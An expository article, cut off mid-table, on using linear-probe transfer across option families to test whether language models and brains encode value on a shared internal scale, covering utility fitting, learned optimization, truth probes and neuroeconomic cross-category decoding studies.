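# Probe transfer across kinds of options as a test for a shared value scale in neural networks

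## What does it mean for a network to value different options on one scale?

A neural network can choose between options that have almost nothing in common. A language model offered a mathematics problem and a short story to write will pick one and complete it. An agent trained in a grid world, a simulated board of squares, will walk to a key or to a gem. Such choices often follow a stable pattern. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models had consistent preferences, many of which they shared. For example, they chose requests to explain a concept over requests for relationship advice.

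A network could produce a stable pattern of choices by scoring every option on a single internal scale and picking the one with the higher score, or by applying separate rules to each kind of option. Probe transfer is a test for distinguishing the two. Researchers train a probe, a simple readout of value, on the network's internal activity for some kinds of option, then check whether it also works for kinds it was not trained on. The idea comes from neuroscience, where such a scale is called a common currency.

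### Two designs, one set of choices

An option family is a set of options of one kind. For example, a mathematics family might contain proving a theorem and adding a column of figures, and a fiction family might contain writing a ghost story and a birthday rhyme. Suppose a language model compares every pair of these four tasks and ranks the theorem first, then the ghost story, the sum, and the rhyme.

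A network with a shared value scale could produce this ranking by computing a number for each task, say 4, 3, 2 and 1, and picking the task with the larger number in each pair. The same comparison works for all six pairs, and it would work for a fifth task from any family once the network had computed its number.

A network with family-specific heuristics has no such number. It has one rule of thumb for mathematics (take the task with more steps) and another for fiction (take the longer piece), and neither applies to the other family. To choose between a mathematics task and a story, it needs a third rule, which is to take the story if it is long and the mathematics is routine, and otherwise to take the mathematics. Applying these rules to the six pairs gives exactly the same ranking as before, even though the network has no number for how good a theorem is compared with a ghost story.

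The grid-world agent could work in either of the same two ways. It might compute a value for the key and for the gem and subtract an amount for the distance to each. Or it might head for any key in sight and go for gems only when no key is left.

If a network uses separate rules to compare options from different families, it needs one rule for each pair of families. Two families need only one rule, but *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts its tasks into 14 topics, and treating each topic as a family would require 91 rules. This counts somewhat against separate rules in a network that handles many kinds of task. The argument is not decisive, because a fixed ranking of the families could replace all 91 rules, with cruder choices as a result, and large networks have room for a great many rules.

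### From choices to utility scores

Researchers need a number for each option before they can look for a value inside the network, and they get it from the network's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B, by answering with one letter. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then had a frequency for each pair, for example choosing the theorem over the ghost story 84 per cent of the time.

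The method for turning frequencies into scores is nearly a century old. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began from the fact that a person who compares two handwriting specimens many times does not always give the same answer. He treated the impression that each specimen makes as something that fluctuates around a typical value, in a bell curve. Specimen A wins whenever its impression on that occasion exceeds B's. In modern notation, option A has a mean score μA and a spread σA, and

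P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z: 0.50 at z = 0, 0.84 at z = 1 and 0.98 at z = 2. If every option has the same spread, and one takes the denominator as the unit of measurement, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

If the theorem has a score of 4, the ghost story 3 and the sum 2, the model should choose the theorem over the ghost story about 84 per cent of the time, and the ghost story over the sum equally often. The theorem scores two points higher than the sum, so the model should choose it over the sum 98 per cent of the time. That last figure follows from the other two, so real choices can contradict it. To find the options' utility scores, a program searches for the numbers that make the whole record of choices most probable.

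Utility scores have no natural unit or zero. In his simplest case, Thurstone used the spread of a single specimen as the unit, which changes the gap behind an 84 per cent preference from 1 to about 1.41 with no change in behaviour. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct". The zero is also arbitrary, because adding 100 to every score leaves all the differences, and so all the predicted choices, the same. A score of zero therefore does not mark the line between tasks a model favours and tasks it would rather avoid. Finding that line takes other measurements. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports a zero point of this kind, which separates experiences that language models treat as good from bad ones that they try to end.

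Only mixed pairs, which offer a choice between options from different families, fix where one family's scores stand relative to another's. If researchers only offered mathematics against mathematics and fiction against fiction, they could raise all the mathematics scores by 100, leave the fiction scores alone, and fit the choices equally well.

### Why consistent choices leave the question open

The fitting procedure puts every option on one line whatever happens inside the network, so it would do this for both the network with separate rules and the network with a shared scale. More generally, by a standard theorem, some utility function reproduces any preferences over a finite set of options that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if every pair has a verdict or a tie, and transitive if preferring x to y and y to z always goes with preferring x to z. The theorem places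 no condition on the mechanism that generates the choices.

Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless took consistent choices as evidence that value systems emerge in language models. Across 23 models, they found that larger models chose more coherently. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle (x over y, y over z, z over x). Scores fitted to the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly predicted 92 per cent of the comparisons held back from the fit, against about 50 per cent for a model that answers at random. These figures show that the choices are not just noise and make it unlikely that the models follow rules that often clash, but the models could still be following rules that fit together. A full set of choice frequencies would be harder for such rules to reproduce than a bare ranking, but the 92 per cent figure ignores those frequencies and counts only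 which option of each pair the model favoured.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that philosophers often remark that utility representations are easy to construct. A better test is whether preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose each version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses the less attractive versions. GPT-5.4 met this standard for 41 per cent of the 3,000 combinations of outcome and alternative when it answered at once, and for 59 per cent when it reasoned first. The standard is strict, since one small decrease across the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, a good fit on a fixed list of outcomes does little to guarantee that a model will order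 close variants of those outcomes consistently.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to the choices of seven models, and these scores predicted held-out choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. They then gave the same models writing tasks, promising that the winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons. The ranking therefore predicts a model's choices but apparently has no effect on how well it writes. This result could come from a shared scale that the network uses only for choice questions, or from a set of rules for answering them. To tell which, researchers have to look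 at the network's computation.

### Activations and probes

A neural network turns its input into an output through arithmetic operations, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each one. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it. The running total of what the layers have added so far is called the residual stream. If a network computes a value for a task in one layer and uses it in a later one, the residual stream is the natural place to look for it.

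A linear probe is about the simplest instrument for looking there:

prediction = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the products and b. For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, and b is 0.1, the prediction is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. To train a value probe, researchers choose w and b so that the predictions come close to the utility scores of the training options, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute a task's value from its description, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

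Gilg and colleagues derived utility scores from their models' choices between pairs of tasks. To collect activations, they showed the models one task at a time and read the residual stream at the marker that closes the user's message. The probe therefore could not succeed by detecting which of two options the model was about to pick.

Even so, a probe that does well on its own training families proves little. Suppose the network with separate rules records just four facts about each task, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

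| Task | Mathematics | Many steps | Fiction | Long | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ghost story | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rhyme | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe with weights 2, 2, 1 and 2 on these four facts, and a constant of zero, reproduces every utility score exactly, although the network contains no valuation. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project by Gilg and colleagues, raises the same worry about real models, where a probe may only detect that a task is a mathematics problem, a kind of task the model happens to prefer.

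A probe trained on the mathematics tasks alone can fit their scores with a constant of 2 and a weight of 2 on "many steps". When applied to fiction, it gives the ghost story and the rhyme the same score, because neither has any mathematical steps. A network with a shared scale would also encode the value itself in its activations, as a number that rises with the utility score in both families. A probe that learned to read this number from the mathematics tasks would score the ghost story above the rhyme without having been trained on any fiction.

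### The test, and a third possibility

If a network scores all its options on one shared scale, a value probe trained on some families of options should also rank the options in a family left out of its training. If the network instead relies on heuristics specific to each family, the probe will have learned features that determine choices only in its training families, so it should rank the held-out family's options no better than chance.

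A third possibility complicates the test: many option families may share a descriptive feature that correlates with value in all of them. In language models, an obvious candidate is harmfulness. Requests for code, stories or legal advice can all be harmful, and a model trained to avoid harm will avoid the harmful requests in each family. A probe trained on code and stories could learn to detect harmfulness and then rank legal requests quite well using that shared cue, rather than value itself. Difficulty could have the same effect in a model that prefers easy tasks of every kind.

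Gilg and colleagues use the example of an ice cream to distinguish evaluation from description. Representing the ice cream as good is an evaluation, while representing it as cold is a description, even if the two always go together on hot days. The earlier report gives a similar example of a system that tracks whether an action leads to food. Its internal signal would correlate closely with value but would still be purely descriptive.

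Successful transfer is evidence against a network relying only on family-specific heuristics, but either a shared scale or a shared cue could explain it. The hypotheses can also be true together. For example, a network might refuse anything harmful, whatever its family, and use separate rules for the remaining choices. A probe would then transfer well for choices between harmful and harmless tasks but fail for choices among harmless ones. To distinguish a scale from a cue, researchers need cases where the two would give different results, such as a change of context that makes a model favour tasks it used to avoid while the tasks themselves stay the same.

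### The link to an explicitly represented objective

The question matters beyond choices between stories and sums because it bears on what kind of algorithm a network has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does not search for ways to do so.

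"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates two kinds of objective. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from what a system does, so even a bottle cap, which does no search, has one. The mesa-objective is the one a learned optimizer actually uses in its search. Utility scores describe a behavioural objective, since researchers infer them from choices. If a value probe transferred to new families of options, that would be some evidence that the network represents a corresponding quantity internally.

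Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect search in systems that face many kinds of task. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, measured in bits (one bit halves the space of possible policies). Let N be the number of kinds of task, each of which needs a policy of its own. If the learned system performs x bits of optimization itself whenever it meets a task, and training must spend f(x) bits to produce a system capable of that, each kind of task receives

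(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term is the share of training left for tuning rules to that kind of task, and it shrinks as N grows, while the second does not. Diverse training therefore favours a system that evaluates candidates as it runs, rather than one that relies on many finely tuned heuristics. The model makes simplifying assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues themselves call questionable, including that the kinds of task have no useful policy in common. Its conclusion is also about search, which is different from a shared value scale. A network could score two given tasks on one scale and pick the higher without generating any candidates of its own. Conversely, a chess program searches millions of positions with an evaluation that applies only to chess.

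How a network represents value matters in practice because it affects what the network does in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. Its training record fits the objectives "reach doors" and "reach red things" equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different places, and where the agent goes depends on what it represents internally.

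## Why would a shared scale make a probe transfer, and when does the inference fail?

A shared value scale does not guarantee that a probe will transfer. The prediction depends on three premises:

1. The network computes one value quantity for options of every family.
2. It encodes that quantity along the same direction in its activations, whatever the family.
3. Training on some families gives the probe weights that read this direction, rather than another feature that goes with value in those families.

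If all three hold, and the noise is small enough relative to the signal, the probe will rank the options correctly in a family it was not trained on. A direction is a fixed set of proportions in which activations change. If a network encodes value along the direction (0.6, 0.8), each extra unit of value raises one activation by 0.6 and another by 0.8. In real networks, a direction involves thousands of activations.

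Researchers use this argument in reverse, inferring whether premise 1 is true from whether a probe transfers. Transfer supports premise 1 only to the extent that it would be unlikely in a network without a shared scale. If the probe fails to transfer, at least one premise is false, but it may be premise 2 or 3 rather than premise 1.

There is some reason to expect premise 2 to hold, because a later layer can use value with a single set of weights if value lies along one direction for every family. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. A linear readout of the network's last hidden layer could recover almost any of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four. But a readout trained on some of the digits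 worked on the others only for the two splits the network had been trained to report. A network that has to act on value might similarly encode it the same way across families. This support is modest, however, because language models learn to produce text, and nothing in that training requires them to report a value.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on which families the researchers train the probe on. If harder mathematics tasks always have higher utility scores, a probe trained on mathematics can fit the scores by reading either value or difficulty. The usual penalty on large weights favours whichever signal is stronger in the activations, which may well be difficulty.

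### The formal version of the test

Bernardi and colleagues gave the test a precise form, which they call cross-condition generalisation. A condition is one type of situation in an experiment, such as a high-value mathematics task. The researchers divide all the conditions into two groups, such as high and low value. They train a linear decoder to tell the groups apart using only some of the conditions, then measure its accuracy on the rest. They average this accuracy over every possible choice of training conditions. The distinction between the groups counts as abstract if the average is clearly higher than it would be if the conditions lay at random points in activation space. A transfer test for value is the case where the distinction is value and the held-out conditions are a whole family.

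The simplest example has four conditions: high- and low-value mathematics, and high- and low-value fiction. If their activations lie at the corners of a rectangle, the line from low to high value in mathematics is parallel to the one in fiction, so a decoder trained on mathematics also works on fiction. If the four points lie at random in a high-dimensional space, a decoder trained on all four can still separate high from low value, but one trained only on mathematics does no better than chance on fiction. Bernardi and colleagues also measure directly how parallel these lines are, and call the result the parallelism score.

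Their recordings show that ordinary decoding accuracy can differ greatly from cross-condition generalisation. Two monkeys learned a task with two sets of rules that alternated without warning. Just after a picture appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions identified the rules in force from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9. A decoder tested on conditions left out of its training did no better than chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the picture appeared, accuracy was about 0.9 for a decoder trained on all conditions and 0.8 on left-out conditions. A value probe that works well on new tasks from its training families could therefore fail completely on a new family.

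### How closely must two value codes align?

Between parallel lines and random points lie many intermediate cases. Suppose that family A encodes value along a direction v_A and family B along v_B, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. A probe trained on A has weights along v_A. For an option in family B with value u, it gives

reading = cosθ · u + noise

because cosθ is the share of v_B that lies along v_A. If values in family B have spread σu and the noise in the reading has spread σn, the correlation between the readings and the true values is

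r = cosθ·σu / √(cos²θ·σu² + σn²)

The table works this out for σu = 1 and two levels of noise.

| cosθ | Angle | r when σn = 0.5 | r when σn = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |

With the higher noise, two codes 60° apart still give a transfer correlation of 0.71, which most researchers would call strong. With the lower noise, codes almost at right angles transfer as well as identical codes do with the higher noise. Strong transfer can therefore occur when codes are only half aligned, or less. Comparing transfer with the probe's accuracy on its own family helps, because that accuracy shows how much noise there is. Under the assumptions of the formula, dividing r/√(1 − r²) for the new family by the same expression for the training family gives cosθ. For correlations of 0.71 on the new family and 0.89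 on the training family, this is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5.

Reading a half-aligned code along v_A would rank the options within family B correctly but get the exchange rate between the families wrong by a factor of two. An option in family B worth 4 would produce a reading of 2, the same as an option in family A worth 2, so the code would not serve as a common currency for anything that read it this way. A correlation computed within one family cannot detect this error or a zero point that differs between families.

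Training one probe on each family and measuring the angle between their weights is not a reliable test of a shared scale, because a probe's weights are not the direction along which the network encodes value. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes how a decoder of brain recordings also gives weight to sources that carry no relevant signal, because they help it cancel noise. For example, if one activation carries value plus noise and a second carries only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first.

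Gilg and colleagues found that probes with nearly orthogonal weights can still partly transfer. They trained separate probes on Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, under seven personas. The cosine between two probes' weights averaged only 0.09, but each probe's readings on the other personas' activations correlated with those personas' utility scores at about 0.44 on average.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, propose a better measure of the similarity between two probes than the ordinary cosine. It weights each direction by how much the activations in the new data vary along it, so directions with no variation don't count. This is equivalent to measuring how closely the two probes' readings correlate on the new data. They compared probes on 24 datasets for sorting text into two classes, such as true and false statements. Their measure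 accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in transfer performance in every setting, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6 per cent.

They also showed mathematically why the measure works. Let s be the gap between the two classes in the probe's readings, divided by the spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and a probe trained on the new data separates them very well, the measure is close to s/√(4 + s²), which is the formula for r above applied to two classes. Computing the measure requires labelled data from the new family, so it helps explain a transfer result but cannot replace the transfer test. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tried it only on two-way classification, not on graded values.

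### Transfer without a shared scale

A shared cue can produce any level of transfer. If a probe measures harmfulness perfectly, and harmfulness correlates with value at 0.7 in the new family, the transfer correlation is 0.7. A half-aligned value code gives almost the same correlation in the noisier column of the table, so the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

A probe can also transfer without a shared value scale if the network's separate heuristics for each family of tasks use the same feature. Suppose a network's rule for mathematics is to choose the task that needs the longer answer, and its separate rule for fiction happens to be the same. It stores expected answer length along one direction because length is useful for many purposes. A probe trained on mathematics will read length and rank the fiction tasks correctly. But the network may have no way to weigh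 a long proof against a short story except a third rule, such as always choosing fiction.

The risk of a false positive grows when researchers test only whether transfer is better than chance. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) describes the general method in brain research of training a classifier in one context and testing it in another to find representations that abstract across both. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests of invariant and configural neural representation* reports that this method produces false findings of invariance, meaning a code that stays the same when the context changes. The study predicted this from theory, then checked it with recordings from the primary visual cortex by training decoders to locate a striped pattern at one orientation and testing them at others.

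Transfer can be statistically significant even when the two codes are nearly orthogonal. By the angle formula, with σu = 1 and σn = 0.5, codes 87° apart give a transfer correlation of about 0.1. In a test with a thousand options, the standard error is about 0.03, so this correlation would be significant.

### A shared scale without transfer

A probe can also fail to transfer even though the network has a shared scale, if the value is encoded in a way that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose a network raises an activation by 1 for each unit of value in mathematics and lowers it by 1 for each unit in fiction, and a later layer corrects the sign according to the family. The network has a shared scale because the later layer ends up with comparable numbers. But a probe trained on that activation for mathematics would rank fiction in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.89 at the higher noise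 level. No linear probe on that activation could work for both families, because recovering the value requires multiplying the activation by a sign that depends on the family.

The direction can also change between layers. Gilg and colleagues trained probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B to predict the same utility scores for the same tasks. The predictions reached a correlation of about 0.6 as early as layer 2. But the directions in layers 2 to 17 were close to perpendicular to those in layers 29 to 59, and probes trained on either group of layers predicted poorly on the other. If a network finished computing the value of short requests in an early layer and the value of long ones in a later layer, a test at any single layer could miss the scale they share.

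Further training can have a similar effect. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave as a sadist. A probe trained on the original model predicted that model's utility scores with a correlation of 0.94, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the sadist's scores with a correlation of 0.71. When they swapped the probes, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.05. The failed transfer is consistent with fine-tuning having either created a new set of preferences, encoded separately, or moved an existing scale to a new direction.

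A training set that is too narrow is perhaps the most common reason for a false negative. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied truth rather than value, but the problem is the same. They trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They scored each probe by how often it rated a random statement of one class above a random statement of the other, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on cases where the model had dropped its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the data worked well everywhere. The researchers conclude that a general direction existed and that the narrower training had failed to find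 it.

However, joint training can succeed without a general code. Suppose five families encode value along five perpendicular directions. A probe whose weights are an equal mixture of the five would read each family's value at 1/√5, or 45 per cent, of its full strength. With σu = 1 and σn = 0.5, its correlation with value would be 0.67 in all five families, but zero in a sixth family whose direction was perpendicular to the other five. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a mixture.

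Their steering experiment on a smaller Llama model supports the same conclusion. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The fair way to fix a narrow training set is therefore to train on many families and still hold one out. Gilg and colleagues found that variety helped with personas. With the total fixed at 2,000 training tasks, drawing them from four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

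A network can also have both general and specific codes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues removed the general truth directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Those probes were accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. Gilg and colleagues likewise found directions for task preferences that work only on familiar topics. Successful transfer therefore does not show that a network uses only the shared code.

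### Keeping two options apart

A deeper objection to premise 2 is that a system that compares options may work better if the premise is partly false. Suppose a monkey sees an offer worth 3 on the left and an offer worth 1 on the right, and its neurons encode both values along the same direction. The activity then reflects a total of 4, and would be the same if the offers were swapped. A separate signal for position does not help, since it shows only that there is an offer on each side. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, point out that even a more elaborate code for value, from which both the 3 and the 1 could be recovered, would not show which value belongs to which side. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

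They propose encoding the left value and the right value along different directions. Any angle θ between the directions works if there is no noise, but with noise, a wider angle makes it easier to tell which offer is better. For two directions of length 1, the difference between the values appears in the activity at √((1 − cosθ)/2) times its true size. This factor is 0 for parallel directions, 0.5 at 60° and 0.71 at a right angle.

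Generalisation, however, requires the directions for left and right value to overlap. If they are at right angles, whatever the brain learns about reading value on the left is useless on the right. At 60° the system keeps about 70 per cent of the sensitivity it would have at a right angle, and a probe trained on left offers still reads right offers with a correlation of 0.71 at the higher noise level. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) argues that the brain's reward regions use this kind of compromise. Hwang and Lee (2025) describe a related problem for sight and touch, in which neurons that merge the two into one value without tracking which sense it came from can lose information that an animal needs.

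Johnston and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of 929 neurons from five brain regions in six macaques: the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the pregenual and posterior cingulate cortex, and the ventral striatum. In each trial, a monkey saw one gamble for juice on one side of a screen, then a second gamble on the other side, and chose by looking at one of them. The researchers used each monkey's choices to estimate how much it valued each gamble. They then measured how each neuron's firing changed with value for gambles on the left and for gambles on the right, and correlated the two patterns across neurons.

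Even if the code were the same on both sides, noise would keep the correlation below 1. In all five regions, the correlation was significantly lower than noise alone could explain, but it was significantly above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate cortex. Decoders trained to tell high from low value on left offers worked better than chance on right offers.

While the monkey looked at the second gamble, however, the neurons encoded its value along a direction at right angles to the one that encoded the remembered value of the first. A probe trained on the offer in view therefore could not have decoded the value of the offer in memory, although the monkeys compared the two and tended to choose the better one. When an offer appeared, its value had much the same code whether it came first or second, so the brain apparently moved the value to a new direction once the offer was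 gone. A researcher who treated offers in view and offers in memory as two families could wrongly conclude that they share no scale.

Some evidence suggests that these angles matter for choice. In their 2022 paper, Johnston and colleagues found that monkeys chose the worse offer more often in sessions where the left and right directions were closer to parallel. In their 2023 paper, they found that when monkeys chose the worse offer, activity in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex shifted towards the pattern for the opposite arrangement of left and right. The 2023 analysis used only 12 sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate cortex. Neither result shows that the angle causes the errors.

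A language model can also keep two options apart by position. It has separate activations for each token, so it can encode the values of two tasks along the same direction at different places in the text. The binding problem returns wherever the model combines information about both options to choose between them. Gilg and colleagues studied one such place in Gemma-3-27B, the marker that closes the user's message. When they copied in the activations at that marker from a prompt with the two tasks in the opposite order, the model's choice flipped in about 84 per cent of cases. The choice still flipped in about 31 per cent of cases when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. So the activations there seem to encode partly which slot to choose and partly which task. A probe trained on tasks shown one at a time, as theirs was, avoids this complication, but its success does not show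 how the model encodes two values when it compares them.

### What each outcome should do to belief

Transfer results should change the odds between a shared scale, a shared cue and family-specific heuristics according to how strongly each hypothesis predicts them. The table gives an example with invented probabilities, where the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and each starts at 33 per cent. The first figure in each cell is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and the second is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the result.

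| Result | Shared scale | Shared cue | Family-specific heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transfer | 0.60 → 57% | 0.40 → 38% | 0.05 → 5% |
| Partial transfer | 0.30 → 32% | 0.40 → 42% | 0.25 → 26% |
| No transfer | 0.10 → 10% | 0.20 → 20% | 0.70 → 70% |

A failure to transfer is strong evidence against a shared scale only if premises 2 and 3 are well supported. The 0.10 in the bottom row applies to a careful test, in which researchers trained the probe on many families, tried several layers, and confirmed that a probe trained on the new family works well there. If they trained the probe on a single family at a single layer, 0.40 might be more realistic, and a failure would lower belief in a shared scale only from 33 to 31 per cent.

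Partial transfer is little evidence for or against a shared scale, because half-aligned codes, weak cues and heuristics that share some features could all produce it. It does count against the simplest version of a shared scale, in which all families of options use the same direction and unit, unless noise explains the loss.

A clearly negative correlation is a fourth possible result. Heuristics with nothing in common would give a correlation near zero, so a strong reversal suggests that the families share a feature that counts for an option in one family and against it in another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues produced such a reversal with truth. They trained a probe on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. In that setting they labelled true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. On ordinary statements the probe scored about 0.28, well below chance. A value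 probe could show the same pattern if a model ranks long answers higher in fiction and lower in coding.

Strong transfer all but rules out heuristics with no features in common, but in the example it favours a shared scale over a shared cue by only 3 to 2. Repeating the test on more families does little to improve those odds if the cue is present in all of them, because a probe that reads a cue such as harmfulness will pass on every one.

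## What did the same test find in human and animal brains?

By 2013, neuroscientists were running transfer tests for value on human brains to find out whether people compare snacks, money and evenings out on one scale. People do choose between such different things, so their brains are a good place to see how the test works in practice.

### Where the idea of a common currency came from

In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham proposed that people make economic choices by computing and comparing subjective values. Ballesta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* that measurements of behaviour cannot verify this. Neuroscientists therefore looked for these values in brain activity.

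*Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, describes some early clues from patients. Doctors linked disorders of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with apathy, indecision and poor economic judgment. Later work led to the hypothesis that this region represents the value of different goods in a common neural currency. Other clues came from the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where the activity of some neurons varies with the subjective value of the goods on offer. *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, a review of this work, calls the discovery of explicit value signals in neurons a central contribution of neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices.

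Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Using fMRI, several teams found that activity in overlapping parts of the vmPFC rose with the value of food, money and consumer goods. This overlap suggested a common currency but is not enough to prove one, as Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017) note in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*.

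Suppose a region has two voxels, one that responds only to food value and one that responds only to money value. Each extra unit of either kind of value raises activity in the matching voxel by 2, so the region's average activity rises by 1 in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the average would see one value signal, even though the region codes food and money value separately. The same can happen inside a single voxel if some of its neurons respond to food and others to money.

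### How cross-category decoding works

Cross-category decoding is a probe transfer test with voxels in place of a network's activations. It usually has five steps:

1. People lie in a scanner and consider options from two or more categories, such as snacks and sums of money.
2. The researchers work out what each option is worth to each person from bids, choices or ratings. They label the options in each category as high or low in value, often by splitting the category at its median.
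3. They train a classifier to tell high from low using the voxel patterns for one category.
4. They apply the classifier, without retraining, to the patterns for another category.
5. They compare its accuracy with 50 per cent, or with the accuracy they get after shuffling the labels.

In the two-voxel example, a classifier trained on food would use only the first voxel, so it would do no better than chance on money.

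Splitting each category at its own median stops the classifier from using the category as a clue to value, but it also discards any difference in overall value between the categories. If every sum of money were worth more than every snack, half of the sums would still be labelled low. Successful transfer therefore cannot show that a snack worth €2 and a sum of €2 produce the same reading, which a common currency would require.

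### The two founding studies

In the first study, published in 2013, researchers scanned 13 people in Dublin while they bid for snacks, sums of money and "trinkets" such as books and DVDs. Each person saw 120 items and bid between €0 and €4 for an 80 per cent chance of getting each one. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid matched or beat it paid that price rather than the bid, so people did best by bidding honestly. Before training the classifiers, the researchers removed the smooth signal that rose with value in each voxel, so the classifiers had to rely on the finer pattern.

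With three categories, there are six ways to train on one and test on another. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the classifiers beat chance in all six. The researchers reported t-values (the average accuracy above 50 per cent divided by its standard error) rather than percentages. The joint test of all six combinations gave a modest t-value of 2.40. People did not have to press a button to bid zero, so the classifiers might have detected button presses rather than value. Without the zero bids, the t-value fell to 1.94 and passed only a more lenient threshold. However, the shared code also appeared in an older data set in which people responded on every trial.

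Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the researchers found one patch with a value code for food and another, further forward, with a value code for trinkets. Separate codes could be useful because thirst should raise the value of a soda but not of salted peanuts. But the evidence for them is indirect. A patch counted as specific if its classifier worked within its own category but did not perform significantly above chance on the others, and a test with 13 people could easily miss a weak shared code. However, the older data set showed the same two patches.

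In *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories* (2014), Gross and colleagues asked people to imagine the pleasure they would get from snack foods and from activities. Classifiers trained on prefrontal activity for either category predicted each person's preferences in the other. Classifiers trained on some participants also predicted the preferences of others. Fine patterns of activity differ between brains, so the signal shared across people was probably fairly coarse.

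### Value or saliency?

Both studies used only rewards. Zhang and colleagues objected that the classifiers might have detected saliency (how much something matters, whether it is good or bad) instead of value. A $100 prize is worth more than a $1 prize, but it is also more arousing and more likely to hold a person's attention. A classifier that detected arousal or attention would transfer from snacks to money just as well as one that detected value.

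Punishments separate the two. A severe electric shock has a very low value but a high saliency. From the worst outcome to the best, value rises steadily, while saliency falls to a minimum at the neutral point and then rises again. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how pleasant they found each prospect, from 1 to 9, and used the rating as its value. For saliency, they took the squared distance from the neutral rating of 5:

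saliency = (rating − 5)²

If every rating is equally common, the correlation between value and saliency depends on which outcomes an experiment includes:

| Outcomes included | Ratings | Correlation of saliency with value |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 5 to 9 | 0.96 |
| Punishments only | 1 to 5 | −0.96 |
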